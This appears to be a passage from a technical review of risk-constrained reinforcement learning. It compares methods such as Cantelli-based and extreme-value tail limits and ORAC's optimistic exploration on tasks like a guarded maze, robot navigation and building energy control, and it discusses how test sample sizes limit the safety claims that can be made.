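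P(C − μ ≥ x) ≤ (σ² + u²) / (x + u)².

The right-hand side is smallest at u = σ²/x, where it equals Cantelli's bound, σ²/(σ² + x²). The program enforces the squared form of the condition, together with μ ≤ d:

B = (1/α − 1)σ² − (d − μ)² ≤ 0.

This condition is stricter than a CVaR or VaR limit at the same d and α, but it is easier to estimate because every episode with a nonzero cost helps determine μ and σ. Suppose α = 0.02, the violation probability is 1%, and every episode has some cost. In a batch of 1,000 episodes, the indicator estimate then uses about 10 episodes, CVaR uses 20, and the Cantelli condition uses all 1,000. Tangri and Calliess prove, under several assumptions, that the relative variances of these estimates are proportional to 1/(pN), 1/(αN) and 1/(fN) respectively, where f is the share of episodes with any cost. As the designer tightens α and violations become rarer, the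 first two variances grow but the third does not. In a test on the icy grid with 30 training runs, the measured variances followed this pattern.

The advantage disappears if costs are so sparse that f is no larger than α. Another exception is that the value of CVaR can become easier to estimate as α shrinks if the cost has a maximum, because the worst outcomes may then all lie close to it. The gradient of CVaR, which is used to improve the policy, does not become easier to estimate.

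The more serious restriction is the assumption that the mean of C⁴ is at most a constant multiple of the squared mean of C². This constant can be very large when disasters are isolated. In the guard example, where a cost of 200 occurs with probability 0.001, it must be at least 827, and a batch of 100 episodes estimates the mean of C² with a standard error almost three times the true value. In about nine batches out of ten, every episode costs 2, so the estimated variance is zero and the short route satisfies the Cantelli condition. The method therefore suits costs such as battery use, where ordinary differences between episodes give some indication of the extremes.

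### Updating the policy

An ordinary critic can learn the mean of the total cost C because C is a sum over steps. Computing the variance also requires the mean of C². Tangri and Calliess write C² as a sum of the amounts each step adds to the square. If the cost so far is y and the next step costs c, the square grows from y² to (y + c)², so the step adds c² + 2yc. For example, three steps costing 1 each add 1, 3 and 5, which total 9, the square of 3. A separate critic learns to predict this augmented cost. The state must include y because the same step adds more to the square when y is larger. With discounting, the formula gains factors of γ, and the state also includes the current discount.

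At each update, the program looks within a trust region around the current policy for the policy with the highest predicted reward that satisfies both B ≤ 0 and μ ≤ d. If it finds none, it takes a recovery step that disregards reward:

- If some policy in the region keeps the predicted mean cost within d, the program picks the one with the lowest B among these.
- If no policy in the region does, the program picks the one with the lowest predicted mean cost.

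Tangri and Calliess bound how far an ordinary update, as opposed to a recovery step, can break the constraints. After such an update, the mean cost exceeds d by at most

A × √(2δ) × γ/(1 − γ)²,

where δ sets the size of the trust region. A is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from taking one action under the new policy instead of the old one. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying A is 1,400. A longer formula bounds B in the same way. The experiments use undiscounted costs, so γ = 1 and both bounds are infinite.

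The theorem also assumes that the old policy's costs are known exactly. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that it leaves out the error from estimating them with a finite number of episodes. The theorem therefore limits the damage from moving to a new policy, but it doesn't cover cases where the old policy seemed safe only because no disaster had happened yet.

### Results and the price in reward

The table gives each method's violation probability and mean reward with α = 0.02. Both are averages over the second half of training in 30 runs, so they describe policies that were still changing. Among the baselines, PPO has no constraint, CPO limits the average of the indicator, CPPO limits CVaR with a multiplier, and CVaR-CPO limits CVaR with a trust region.

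| Method | Walking on a battery | Avoiding hazards | Icy grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 69.4%, reward 1,321 | 51.2%, reward 69.0 | 30.8%, reward 1.00 |
| CPO with indicator | 3.0%, reward 203 | 6.0%, reward 12.1 | 4.1%, reward 0.96 |
| CPPO | 4.8%, reward 48 | 4.5%, reward 7.3 | 35.4%, reward 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8%, reward 123 | 1.5%, reward 6.4 | 2.0%, reward 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2%, reward 81 | 1.1%, reward 4.0 | 1.6%, reward 0.67 |

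Canary had the lowest violation probability on all three tasks. CPO with the indicator exceeded 2% on each of them, as expected from the theory of sparse signals. On the icy grid, CPPO did no better than PPO. Tangri and Calliess tried twelve settings for CPPO there, and the violation probability was between 32% and 37% with every one, so poor tuning is an unlikely explanation.

Canary earned 94% less reward than PPO on the first two tasks and a third less on the icy grid. Any effective limit on violations would cause part of that loss. Comparing Canary with CVaR-CPO gives a better idea of how much reward is lost to the Cantelli condition itself. In the hazard task, both methods kept 87% of runs within 2% violations. CVaR-CPO earned 6.4 and Canary 4.0, though the runs varied too much to be sure of the difference. On the icy grid, CVaR-CPO earned 0.93 and Canary 0.67, but only 53% of CVaR-CPO's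 runs stayed within 2%, compared with 87% of Canary's. On the battery task, only Canary was reliable, and it had a tenth of the violations that the designer had allowed.

The experiment doesn't establish how much of Canary's success comes from steadier estimates and how much from aiming at a stricter target. Training CVaR-CPO with a smaller α would help separate these effects.

The results support using Cantelli's inequality rather than the normal distribution to judge the tail. In the trained agents, the limit lay about 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost in the battery task and 5.0 in the hazard task. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation understates the observed violation rates by factors of about two million and 30,000. Cantelli's inequality gives upper bounds of 2.6% and 3.8%, about 13 and 3.5 times the average observed rates.

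### Extrapolating from the largest costs

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the far tail by fitting a curve to the largest costs in the data and extending it. They rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes. One of its main theorems states that, for many distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a threshold approach a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises:

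P(excess > z) = (1 + ξz/s)^(−1/ξ).

The scale s sets the typical size of an excess. The shape ξ determines how quickly large excesses become rare. The tail is heavy if ξ is positive, falls off exponentially as ξ approaches 0, and ends at a maximum if ξ is negative.

Suppose the mean cost is 10 and a quarter of episodes cost more, with s = 5. If ξ is close to 0, one episode in 100 costs more than 26, and one in 10,000 costs more than 49. If ξ = 0.2, these figures are 33 and 105. The two curves differ moderately within the range of the data, but by a factor of about two beyond it. Gao and colleagues fit the curve to 20 samples. Even if all 20 exceed the threshold, the usual large-sample formula gives ξ a standard error of about 0.27, which is too large to distinguish these two tails.

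The program uses the mean cost as its threshold and requires

mean cost + extrapolated excess ≤ d,

where the extrapolated excess is a high quantile of the fitted curve. A trust-region method then updates the policy. To make better use of rare events, the program also replays stored samples more often if their rewards or costs are extreme. It ranks each sample by its position on two fitted curves, one for reward and one for cost, and replays it in proportion to the sum of the two ranks. Unless the program corrects for this, its critics will learn that extreme events are more common than they are, which is cautious for cost but optimistic for reward.

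Because extreme samples are scarce, the program also includes samples from earlier policies in the fit. It multiplies each stored cost by the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. This corrects the mean but not the tail. For example, if the ratio is 1.5, an episode with a cost of 20 enters the fit as 30, even though no episode had a cost of 30.

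Gao and colleagues also prove that their quantile estimate has a lower variance than ordinary quantile regression, but they assume both methods use the same number of samples. In the example above, only a quarter of episodes exceed the threshold. For the cost exceeded in 1% of episodes, their formulas give a variance that is 76% lower with equal numbers of samples, but only 3% lower with equal numbers of episodes.

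Gao and colleagues trained the method six times on each of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25. Its average cost soon fell below the limit and stayed there, while CPO exceeded the limit in one navigation task and the worst-case soft actor-critic exceeded it in two tasks. They also scored each method by dividing its average reward by the share of training episodes with a violation plus a small constant. The new method scored highest on seven of the eight tasks, but its lead was under 4% on four of them. Fitting the curves took about eight seconds of a twelve-hour training run.

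These results show less about the tail than the method's name suggests. The program raises the level of the extrapolated quantile while the mean cost is above d and lowers it while the mean is below d. If the mean stays below d for long enough, the extrapolated excess shrinks to zero and only the limit on the average cost remains. A designer therefore can't use the method to enforce a chosen risk level. The theorem's guarantee of "strict constraint satisfaction" also applies to the expected cost of the updated policy, not to the cost of each episode.

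### When extrapolation is justified

Gao and colleagues justify their extrapolation by comparing the fitted curves with the costs recorded in training, and find that a Pareto curve fits better than a normal one. They concede that the Pareto curve may fit badly when extreme costs differ little from ordinary ones, because the theorem requires a sufficiently high threshold. They suggest transforming the costs to enlarge these differences.

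The mean is a low threshold by this standard, since half of all episodes may exceed it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, used here to measure fit, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap is always small beyond the largest observed cost, even if the curve's estimate of how often disasters happen there is off by a factor of a hundred.

Extrapolation also assumes that future disasters will be larger versions of events already in the data. This is plausible for speeds, forces or financial losses, which vary continuously. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients (2024)* uses a similar fit to estimate CVaR, with a high threshold instead of the mean. In simulations that included hedging financial options, this estimate could outperform the plain average of the worst outcomes, which performed poorly when tail data were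 scarce. The method works only for policies with few parameters, because it finds the gradient by changing each parameter slightly and measuring the effect.

The assumption fails in the guarded maze, because a curve fitted to episodes that all have a cost of 2 cannot predict the guard's cost of 20. A designer has to learn about the guard from another source, such as the simulator's code or a record of past accidents.

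### How much a clean test shows

Testing a finished policy is simpler than training one, because the policy no longer changes. If its violation probability is p, it completes n independent episodes without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large. If the true probability were higher than the bound, a clean test would happen less than 5% of the time. The bound is about 26% for n = 10, 3% for n = 100 and 1% for n = 300. Showing that p is at most 5% takes 59 clean episodes, and showing that it is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000.

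Each violation observed in testing raises the upper bound on the violation probability. With one violation in 100 episodes, the bound is 4.7%, and with two it is 6.2%. A designer confirming a 5% VaR limit with 100 episodes can therefore accept at most one violation. A policy with a true violation probability of 2%, well within the limit, would fail this test 60% of the time. A test with more episodes would fail fewer policies like this one and detect more of those that exceed the limit.

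The table applies the bound to the test sizes of several studies discussed earlier. The last column is hypothetical because some of the tested policies did violate their limits.

| Study | Test episodes per policy | Expected number in the worst 5% | Upper bound if none is a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, navigation | 10 | 0.5 | 26% |
| Kim and Oh, real robot | 10 | 0.5 | 26% |
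| Yang and colleagues | 100 | 5 | 3.0% |
| Moghimi and Ávila Pires | 1,000 | 50 | 0.3% |

Tests with ten episodes can't confirm even a 5% violation limit. Tests with 100 episodes can reveal a common failure, but their CVaR estimates rest on only a few outcomes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail (2026)* uses 100 test episodes, with α = 0.1 and a limit of 25. On one walking task, four of five trained policies met the limit and the fifth had a CVaR of 28.3. Each policy's CVaR is the mean of its worst ten episodes, so one or two unusual episodes could have determined whether it met the limit.

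### One policy or many training runs

Researchers often train several policies with the same method and different random seeds, then pool the test results. The pooled violation rate describes the training method, but an operator usually deploys only one policy. Suppose two policies never violate the limit and a third does so in 3% of episodes. The pooled rate is 1%, which is wrong for all three. If Yang and colleagues' 300 pooled episodes had contained no violations, the upper bound on the average violation probability of the three policies would have been 1%. The bound for any single policy would have been 3%, because each was tested in only 100 episodes.

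The number of training runs matters more than the number of test episodes for judging how reliably a method produces safe policies. If three runs all produce safe policies, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of unsafe runs is 63%. With equally clean results, the bound would be 39% for the six runs that Gao and colleagues used and about 10% for the 30 that Tangri and Calliess used. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, one of the five runs on the walking task failed, and a random choice of three would have missed it 40% of the time. Most of the study's other results come from three runs.

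Choosing the best of many policies by its test result also invalidates the bound. Suppose a designer tests 20 policies for 100 episodes each, and every policy has a violation probability of 3%. There is a 62% chance that at least one completes its test without a violation. The designer would need to test the chosen policy again on new episodes before claiming a bound of 3%.

### Making failures happen more often

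Importance sampling makes rare events more frequent in a simulator, then corrects for the change by weighting each episode by its true probability divided by its probability in the altered simulator. In the maze, a tester could raise the guard probability from 0.001 to 0.1. Each episode with a guard then has a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. A test of 1,000 episodes on the short route includes about 100 with a guard and estimates the violation probability with a standard error of about 9.5% of the true value. An ordinary test would need about 111,000 episodes to be as precise.

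This is easy in the maze because the tester knows which event causes violations. For a walking robot or a simulated car, the dangerous situations are hard to find. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation (2018)* notes that ordinary random testing can miss failures entirely, and that failures are too rare to guide a search well. It proposes using related but less robust agents, which fail more often, to learn where failures occur. The tester then concentrates on situations where those agents fail and weights the results to keep the estimated failure probability unbiased. The method can also reuse data from the agent's training. In humanoid control and simulated driving, it found catastrophic failures and estimated their rates in minutes to hours instead of days.

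The method's speed depends on the weaker agents failing in similar ways to the final one. If the final agent has a weakness of its own, the tester may rarely try the situations that expose it. The estimate stays unbiased as long as those situations have some chance of being selected, but a single test could still miss them and underestimate the failure rate. A deliberate search for failures without weights can prove that one exists and give the designer an example to work from, but it can't show how often the failure would happen. Neither approach can find a failure that the simulator can't produce.

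## Lost reward, timid exploration and the choice of risk level

A tail limit usually lowers the reward that an agent earns. The limit may rule out the most rewarding policy, as it does in the guarded maze, where that policy is to always take the short route. Training may also fail to find the best policy that the limit allows. A better training method can recover reward lost in training without reducing protection, but only a looser limit can recover reward lost because a policy was ruled out.

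### Excluded policies and missed policies

The reward gap between a cautious agent and an unconstrained one includes both the reward given up to meet the limit and the reward lost through poor training. Showing that training is at fault requires a policy that meets the same limit and earns more. In Yang and colleagues' navigation experiment, the agent trained at α = 0.9 also met the limit at α = 0.5 and earned more than the agent trained at α = 0.5, so the limit can't explain the difference.

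*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) reports a similar case. The agent starts to the right of a circular forbidden zone and earns more the closer it gets to the centre. The best permitted place is in a corridor on the far side. In the simplest version, the agent can't enter the zone, and each attempt to enter incurs a cost of 1. The worst-case soft actor-critic, trained at α = 0.5, ended with an average return of −19.0 and a mean cost of 1.65. SAC-Lagrangian reached −14.5 with no cost. A policy that incurs no cost satisfies every tail limit, so here too the lost reward comes from training.

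Eckel and colleagues conclude that the risk-averse method explores poorly and settles on safe but very conservative behaviour, though they trained each method only three times. Excessive caution doesn't explain all of its failures, because on three standard robot tasks the method received little reward and also exceeded its cost limit.

### How an early overestimate lasts

McCarthy and colleagues found that the worst-case soft actor-critic often takes neither route in the guarded maze. The agent could have taken the long route, gained the 16 points for reaching the goal and stayed within the cost limit, so every run that ends away from the goal is a failure of training.

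They infer from the agents' behaviour that these failures come from critics that overestimate the cost of the long route. Suppose the true tail cost there is 4, but a critic's early estimate is 8, which is above the limit. Training then steers the agent away from the route, so the agent collects no experience that could correct the estimate. An estimate that is too low doesn't persist in this way, because the agent takes the route and incurs the true cost.

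Early estimates may be too high because a critic predicts the cost of continuing with the present policy, and a half-trained agent may wander back through the toll. If it pays the toll twice, the long route does cost 8 for that agent.

The Lagrange multiplier only partly corrects this timidity. While the agent avoids both tolls, its cost is below the limit, so the multiplier falls and reward counts for more. But an agent that has never reached the goal by the long route has not learned that this route leads to reward.

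### Optimistic exploration

McCarthy and colleagues try to break this loop with ORAC, the optimistic risk-averse actor-critic. It trains its main policy as the worst-case soft actor-critic does, but collects experience with a more adventurous one. To choose an exploratory action, the program does the following:

1. It calculates an optimistic reward. Two critics predict the future reward, and the program adds β_R times their standard deviation to their mean. For two critics, the standard deviation is half the difference between them. With β_R = 3, as in the maze, predictions of 10 and 12 give 11 + 3 × 1 = 14.
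2. It calculates an optimistic tail cost. Several quantile critics predict the distribution of future cost. For each quantile, the program subtracts β_C times the critics' standard deviation from their mean, then averages the highest quantiles. With β_C = 2, if one critic puts all the relevant quantiles at 6 and another puts them at 10, the result is 8 − 2 × 2 = 4.
3. It adjusts the weight on cost from λ to

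   max(0, λ − (d − optimistic tail cost)).

4. It finds the direction in which a small change to the action would most increase the optimistic reward minus the weighted tail cost, and moves the centre of the policy's action distribution that way.

In the example, the critics' average of 8 would keep the agent off the long route, but the optimistic value of 4 lets the agent try it. The program is optimistic only about what the agent hasn't yet learned. Once all the critics have learned that the worst 5% of episodes on the short route have a cost of 20, they agree, so the program subtracts nothing.

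The adjusted weight has the same purpose. With d = 5, an optimistic tail cost of 4 lowers the weight by 1, and one of 20 raises it by 15. However, the formula subtracts a cost from λ, although λ is measured in reward per unit of cost. A designer who switches from euros to cents has to divide λ by 100, but the adjustment becomes 100 times as large. The balance between reward and caution during exploration thus depends on the unit of cost.

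The shift size δ starts at 4 and falls steadily to zero by the end of training. McCarthy and colleagues describe δ as a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Their printed formula moves the centre by δ standard deviations, which gives a divergence of δ²/2, or 8 at the start, so early exploration is bolder than their description implies.

### Results in the maze

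The researchers trained each method ten times for 500,000 steps, with d = 5 and α = 0.05. If a run never found the long route, they counted it as taking all 500,000 steps. The average in the last column excludes those runs.

| Guard probability | Method | Runs that found the long route | Average steps, failures included | Average steps, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Worst-case soft actor-critic | 60% | 308,000 | 180,000 |
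| 0.15 | ORAC | 100% | 230,000 | 230,000 |
| 0.10 | Worst-case soft actor-critic | 30% | 425,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.10 | ORAC | 80% | 263,000 | 204,000 |

If the methods were equally good, success rates at least this far apart would occur in about 9% of such comparisons at p = 0.15 and 7% at p = 0.10. For the two settings together, the figure is below 1%, so the improvement is probably real.

ORAC clearly improves the chance of finding the route at all. McCarthy and colleagues also conclude that it learns faster, but at p = 0.15 this is true only because of how they count failures. The baseline's successful runs were quicker than ORAC's, though those runs may have had lucky starting conditions.

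The extra point gave both methods a hint. In early experiments, agents got stuck in the upper right corner of the maze without exploring the long route enough, so the researchers placed the point there. A designer can add such a hint only after working out where the good route lies. Without the hint, both methods might succeed less often.

The experiment also doesn't show that the overestimated cost was the cause, because ORAC is optimistic about reward and cost at once, and either change could have led agents to the long route. Training one version with β_R = 0 and another with β_C = 0 would help separate the two effects.

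### Robot navigation

For the next experiment, McCarthy and colleagues switched both methods to Kim and colleagues' threshold search for calculating CVaR, because the original quantile version exceeded its tail limits in Safety Gymnasium. With a limit of 10 at α = 0.5, the quantile version's CVaR was 14.3 on one task and 25.8 on another, compared with 9.0 and 13.0 for the threshold search. In the maze, however, the threshold search never found the long route under any conditions they tried.

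In the two tasks, a simulated robot must reach a goal (PointGoal) or press the right button among moving obstacles (PointButton). The researchers trained each method ten times for five million steps and tested each policy for 100 episodes. The tail cost in the table is the CVaR at the level used in training, or at α = 0.5 for SAC-Lagrangian.

| Method | PointGoal reward | PointGoal tail cost | PointButton reward | PointButton tail cost |
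|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 ± 0.6 | 25.4 ± 6.4 | 14.6 ± 4.7 | 29.4 ± 6.3 |
| Worst-case, α = 0.5 | 33.8 ± 0.5 | 8.7 ± 2.0 | 14.2 ± 3.5 | 11.9 ± 2.8 |
| ORAC, α = 0.5 | 34.2 ± 1.2 | 8.9 ± 1.5 | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 9.6 ± 3.5 |
| Worst-case, α = 0.25 | 32.1 ± 1.3 | 10.6 ± 5.4 | 10.1 ± 3.7 | 11.4 ± 2.8 |
| ORAC, α = 0.25 | 32.8 ± 2.4 | 10.0 ± 2.9 | 11.2 ± 3.1 | 12.7 ± 4.7 |

ORAC met its tail limit in three of the four cases and missed it on PointButton at α = 0.25. The baseline met the limit in only one, though two of its misses were small. At the same risk level, ORAC earned slightly more reward in three cases and slightly less in the fourth. All these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the table gives little reason to prefer either method.

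ORAC's success on PointButton at α = 0.5 also depends on its settings. Changing β_C from 1 to 0.5 gave a tail cost of 14.3, and changing it to 1.5 gave 10.3. Changing β_R from 4 to 2 gave 11.7, and changing it to 5 gave 13.5. Only the settings used in the main experiment met the limit. Changing the number of cost critics had no consistent effect. With three critics, the baseline's tail cost was 10.8, while ORAC's was 14.6. These extra tests used only four runs each, so some of the differences may be noise.

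Halving α reduced the baseline's reward by about 5% on PointGoal and 29% on PointButton. The large loss on PointButton could come from the stricter limit or from harder training, and ORAC's 19% loss doesn't show which.

### A building with power cuts

In CityLearn, a simulation of building energy use, the agent must reduce the building's demand on the electricity grid while keeping the temperature comfortable. Random power cuts can last for hours, leaving the agent with only solar power and its battery. McCarthy and colleagues expected a risk-averse agent to prepare by storing electricity. They trained each method ten times at α = 0.05, with a monthly limit of 720 on temperature cost.

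| Method | Reward | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst 5% | Share of energy demand unmet in power cuts | Share of power-cut steps outside the temperature band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | −606 | 773 | 861 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Worst-case | −1,418 | 623 | 700 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| ORAC | −1,299 | 630 | 703 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Both risk-averse methods met the tail limit, but their rewards were more than twice as far below zero as SAC-Lagrangian's. ORAC recovered 118 of the 812 points the baseline lost, about 15%. This gain is larger than chance would usually produce with ten runs per method, and it shows that at least that much of the loss came from training.

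The remaining loss is hard to attribute because SAC-Lagrangian exceeded even its average limit of 720 and earned some of its reward by doing so. An agent that met the average limit would probably have earned less, so the reward lost to the tail limit is probably smaller than the difference in the table.

The tail limit also had less effect on the tail specifically than one might expect. Compared with SAC-Lagrangian, the baseline reduced both the mean cost and the mean of the worst 5% by about 19%. It seems to have kept the building more comfortable in general rather than specifically avoiding bad months. A limit of about 630 on the average cost might have had a similar effect.

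During power cuts, ORAC kept the temperature within bounds more often than either of the other methods, but SAC-Lagrangian left the least energy demand unmet. The expected advantage in storing electricity therefore doesn't appear in these results.

### Safety during training

A tail limit on the finished policy does not constrain the training episodes that produced it. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC doesn't guarantee safe exploration and aims only for safety at deployment. Its optimism sends the agent to states where the critics disagree about cost, and some of those will be dangerous. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot each mistake may require a repair.

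Eckel and colleagues show that the method with the safer final policy can be the more dangerous one during training. They measure the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a share of the episode, and average it over the worst batches of training episodes. In the hardest version of their circle task, constrained policy optimization (CPO) and the worst-case soft actor-critic had the same overall rate of unsafe steps in training. In the last third of training, however, the longest run took up 20% of an episode for CPO and 50% for the worst-case method. After training, the worst-case method had a mean cost of 0.01, while CPO had a mean cost of 8.3, above the limit of 5.

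Some methods stop the agent before it violates a constraint, or draw a new action when the predicted cost is too high. McCarthy and colleagues object that these methods rely on strong assumptions, such as prior knowledge of the environment or a policy already known to be safe, and may make exploration even more timid. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Spaan and Kooij (2026) want cost limits to hold during data collection as well as deployment. They attribute violations to exploration that ignores cost and to critics that underestimate it. The error suspected in the maze was the opposite, an overestimate. The agent corrects an underestimate through experience, but only by incurring the cost.

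### When a stricter limit improves average results

Moghimi and Ávila Pires argue that stricter constraints have improved performance even on benchmarks that check only average cost. Every policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets an average limit with the same d, so the best policy under the average limit gets at least as much reward as the best policy under the CVaR limit. A stricter limit can therefore help only through its effect on training, or because conditions change after training.

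A tail limit helps when an agent trained with a limit on average cost exceeds that limit. SAC-Lagrangian had mean costs of 15.5 on PointGoal and 19.7 on PointButton, above the limit of 10. The agents with tail limits all had mean costs below 7. On a benchmark that first checks the average limit and then compares rewards, they rank above SAC-Lagrangian on both tasks, despite earning slightly less reward. But any safety margin might achieve this, including a lower limit on average cost.

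When training with an average limit works, the advantage disappears. In the driving task that Moghimi and Ávila Pires used to compare variants, all three versions with an average limit met it. Each also earned more than either version with a limit on the expected excess, so the looser constraint did better by the benchmark's standard.

They also point to good results from the excess limit at a budget of zero, where their agents earned high rewards with almost no cost. But when costs are never negative, the excess over a budget of zero is the cost itself, so the excess limit and the average limit are the same constraint. Any difference between the agents must therefore come from how they learned.

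Earlier methods on their list also changed both the constraint and the training procedure. One ended the episode at the first violation, and another trained the agent to seek reward only after it was reliably meeting its constraints. These training changes may have contributed as much to the methods' gains as the stricter constraints did.

The best evidence that caution can raise average reward comes from tests under changed conditions. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in simulation. The constraint applied to the reward, with no separate cost. As in Ying and colleagues' CPPO, it kept the mean reward of the worst episodes above a threshold that moved during training, so α set the degree of caution but not a fixed level of safety.

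Zeng and Dixit trained policies at five risk levels, from α = 0.05 to 0.75, and one with PPO and no constraint, then tested them in eight altered simulations. No single risk level was best in all eight. When the velocity sensor drifted or the motors responded late, the α = 0.05 policy had nearly twice PPO's mean reward, both across all episodes and in the worst ones. It also did best on rough ground and when something pushed the robot. On slippery ground and with outdated sensor readings, α = 0.25 was best. PPO did best on a slope and with altered motor strength, the two conditions they consider closest to training.

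### Choosing α and d

A designer can derive α and d from two limits, one on how often the cost exceeds an ordinary threshold and one on how often a disaster of a given size happens.

Suppose at most 5% of trips may cost more than 5, and at most one trip in 200 may cost 20 or more. A CVaR limit with d = 5 and α = 0.05 meets the first requirement. For the disaster, recall that if costs are never negative, a CVaR limit allows a cost of K or more in at most a share αd/K of episodes, for any K above d. With K = 20 this share is 0.05 × 5/20, or one trip in 80, which is too many. The designer needs

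αd ≤ 0.005 × 20 = 0.1.

Lowering α to 0.02 or d to 2 achieves this, but d = 2 also rules out the long route in the maze, which costs 4 every time. With α = 0.02 and d = 5, the long route stays within the limit. At p = 0.10, the agent may then take the short route in one episode out of 80, and it meets a guard in one out of 800. Lowering α suits a designer who can accept a steady moderate cost but not a rare large one.

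A smaller α also leaves fewer tail episodes to learn from. If only the frequency of violations matters, a VaR limit makes the calculation unnecessary.

It helps to train at several risk levels and test each policy against every limit. If a policy trained at another level meets the intended limit and earns more, the designer can use it instead. The α = 0.9 agent in Yang and colleagues' study is such a policy. If no tested policy does better, the lost reward may come from the limit itself, though the runs may also have missed a better policy.

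### Changing the limit after training

When the policy takes the budget as an input, as in Moghimi and Ávila Pires, an operator can see how much reward each limit gives up before choosing one. In their harder driving task, an agent with budgets of zero for entering hazards, touching vases and moving vases earned a reward of −0.33. Raising a single budget to 25 increased the reward to 2.36 for hazards, 2.17 for touching vases and 6.58 for moving them. Raising the budgets for hazards and for moving vases together increased it to 13.30, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined. An operator who tests one limit at a time can therefore underestimate how much reward would be gained by relaxing several.

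This works only for budgets within the range used in training, and it changes the limit, not the risk level. *Risk-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* describes a model that takes the risk measure as an input, so the policy can adapt to different degrees of caution. The risk measure is part of the objective, so the model doesn't enforce a limit on cost.

Another approach is to train several policies and choose between them during operation. This was quick in the four-legged robot study, where one training run took about 15 minutes. Zeng and Dixit first compared three of the policies on a real robot, using flat ground, a ramp, and artificial grass with soft cones hidden underneath. All three policies always succeeded on flat ground.

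| Policy | Flat, reward per second | Ramp, success | Ramp, reward per second | Grass, success | Grass, reward per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 1.05 | 55% | 0.95 | 85% | 1.01 |
| α = 0.25 | 1.31 | 70% | 1.32 | 60% | 1.14 |
| PPO | 1.35 | 30% | 1.18 | 55% | 1.09 |

The most cautious policy was the steadiest on grass, but on the ramp it took short steps and failed to climb in 30% of trials. At full speed it sometimes stopped moving, like the agents that stay put in the maze. Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials per policy on each surface, but a 30% failure rate would then mean 4.5 failures. The percentages would fit 20 trials. Either way, there are too few trials to establish the finer differences.

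A multi-armed bandit, a method for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, selected the policy automatically. It adds a margin to each policy's average reward so far, with a larger margin for policies that it has tried less often or whose rewards vary more. It then runs the policy with the highest total and updates the averages. In seven trials on each surface, it settled on PPO for flat ground and the α = 0.25 policy for the ramp within about two minutes. On grass, it chose the two almost equally often.

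The program thus rejected α = 0.05 on grass, although that policy had the highest success rate there. Because it compares only average reward, it can undo the caution that the designer trained into the policies. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that it doesn't favour safer policies with lower rewards, and leave including risk to future work. The program also has to run the less safe policies to learn how they perform. After 1,250 steps on the ramp, it was still choosing PPO 54% of the time, even though PPO had succeeded in only 30% of the earlier ramp trials. A failure that happens once in several hours of walking will rarely occur within two minutes, so it will seldom influence the choice.
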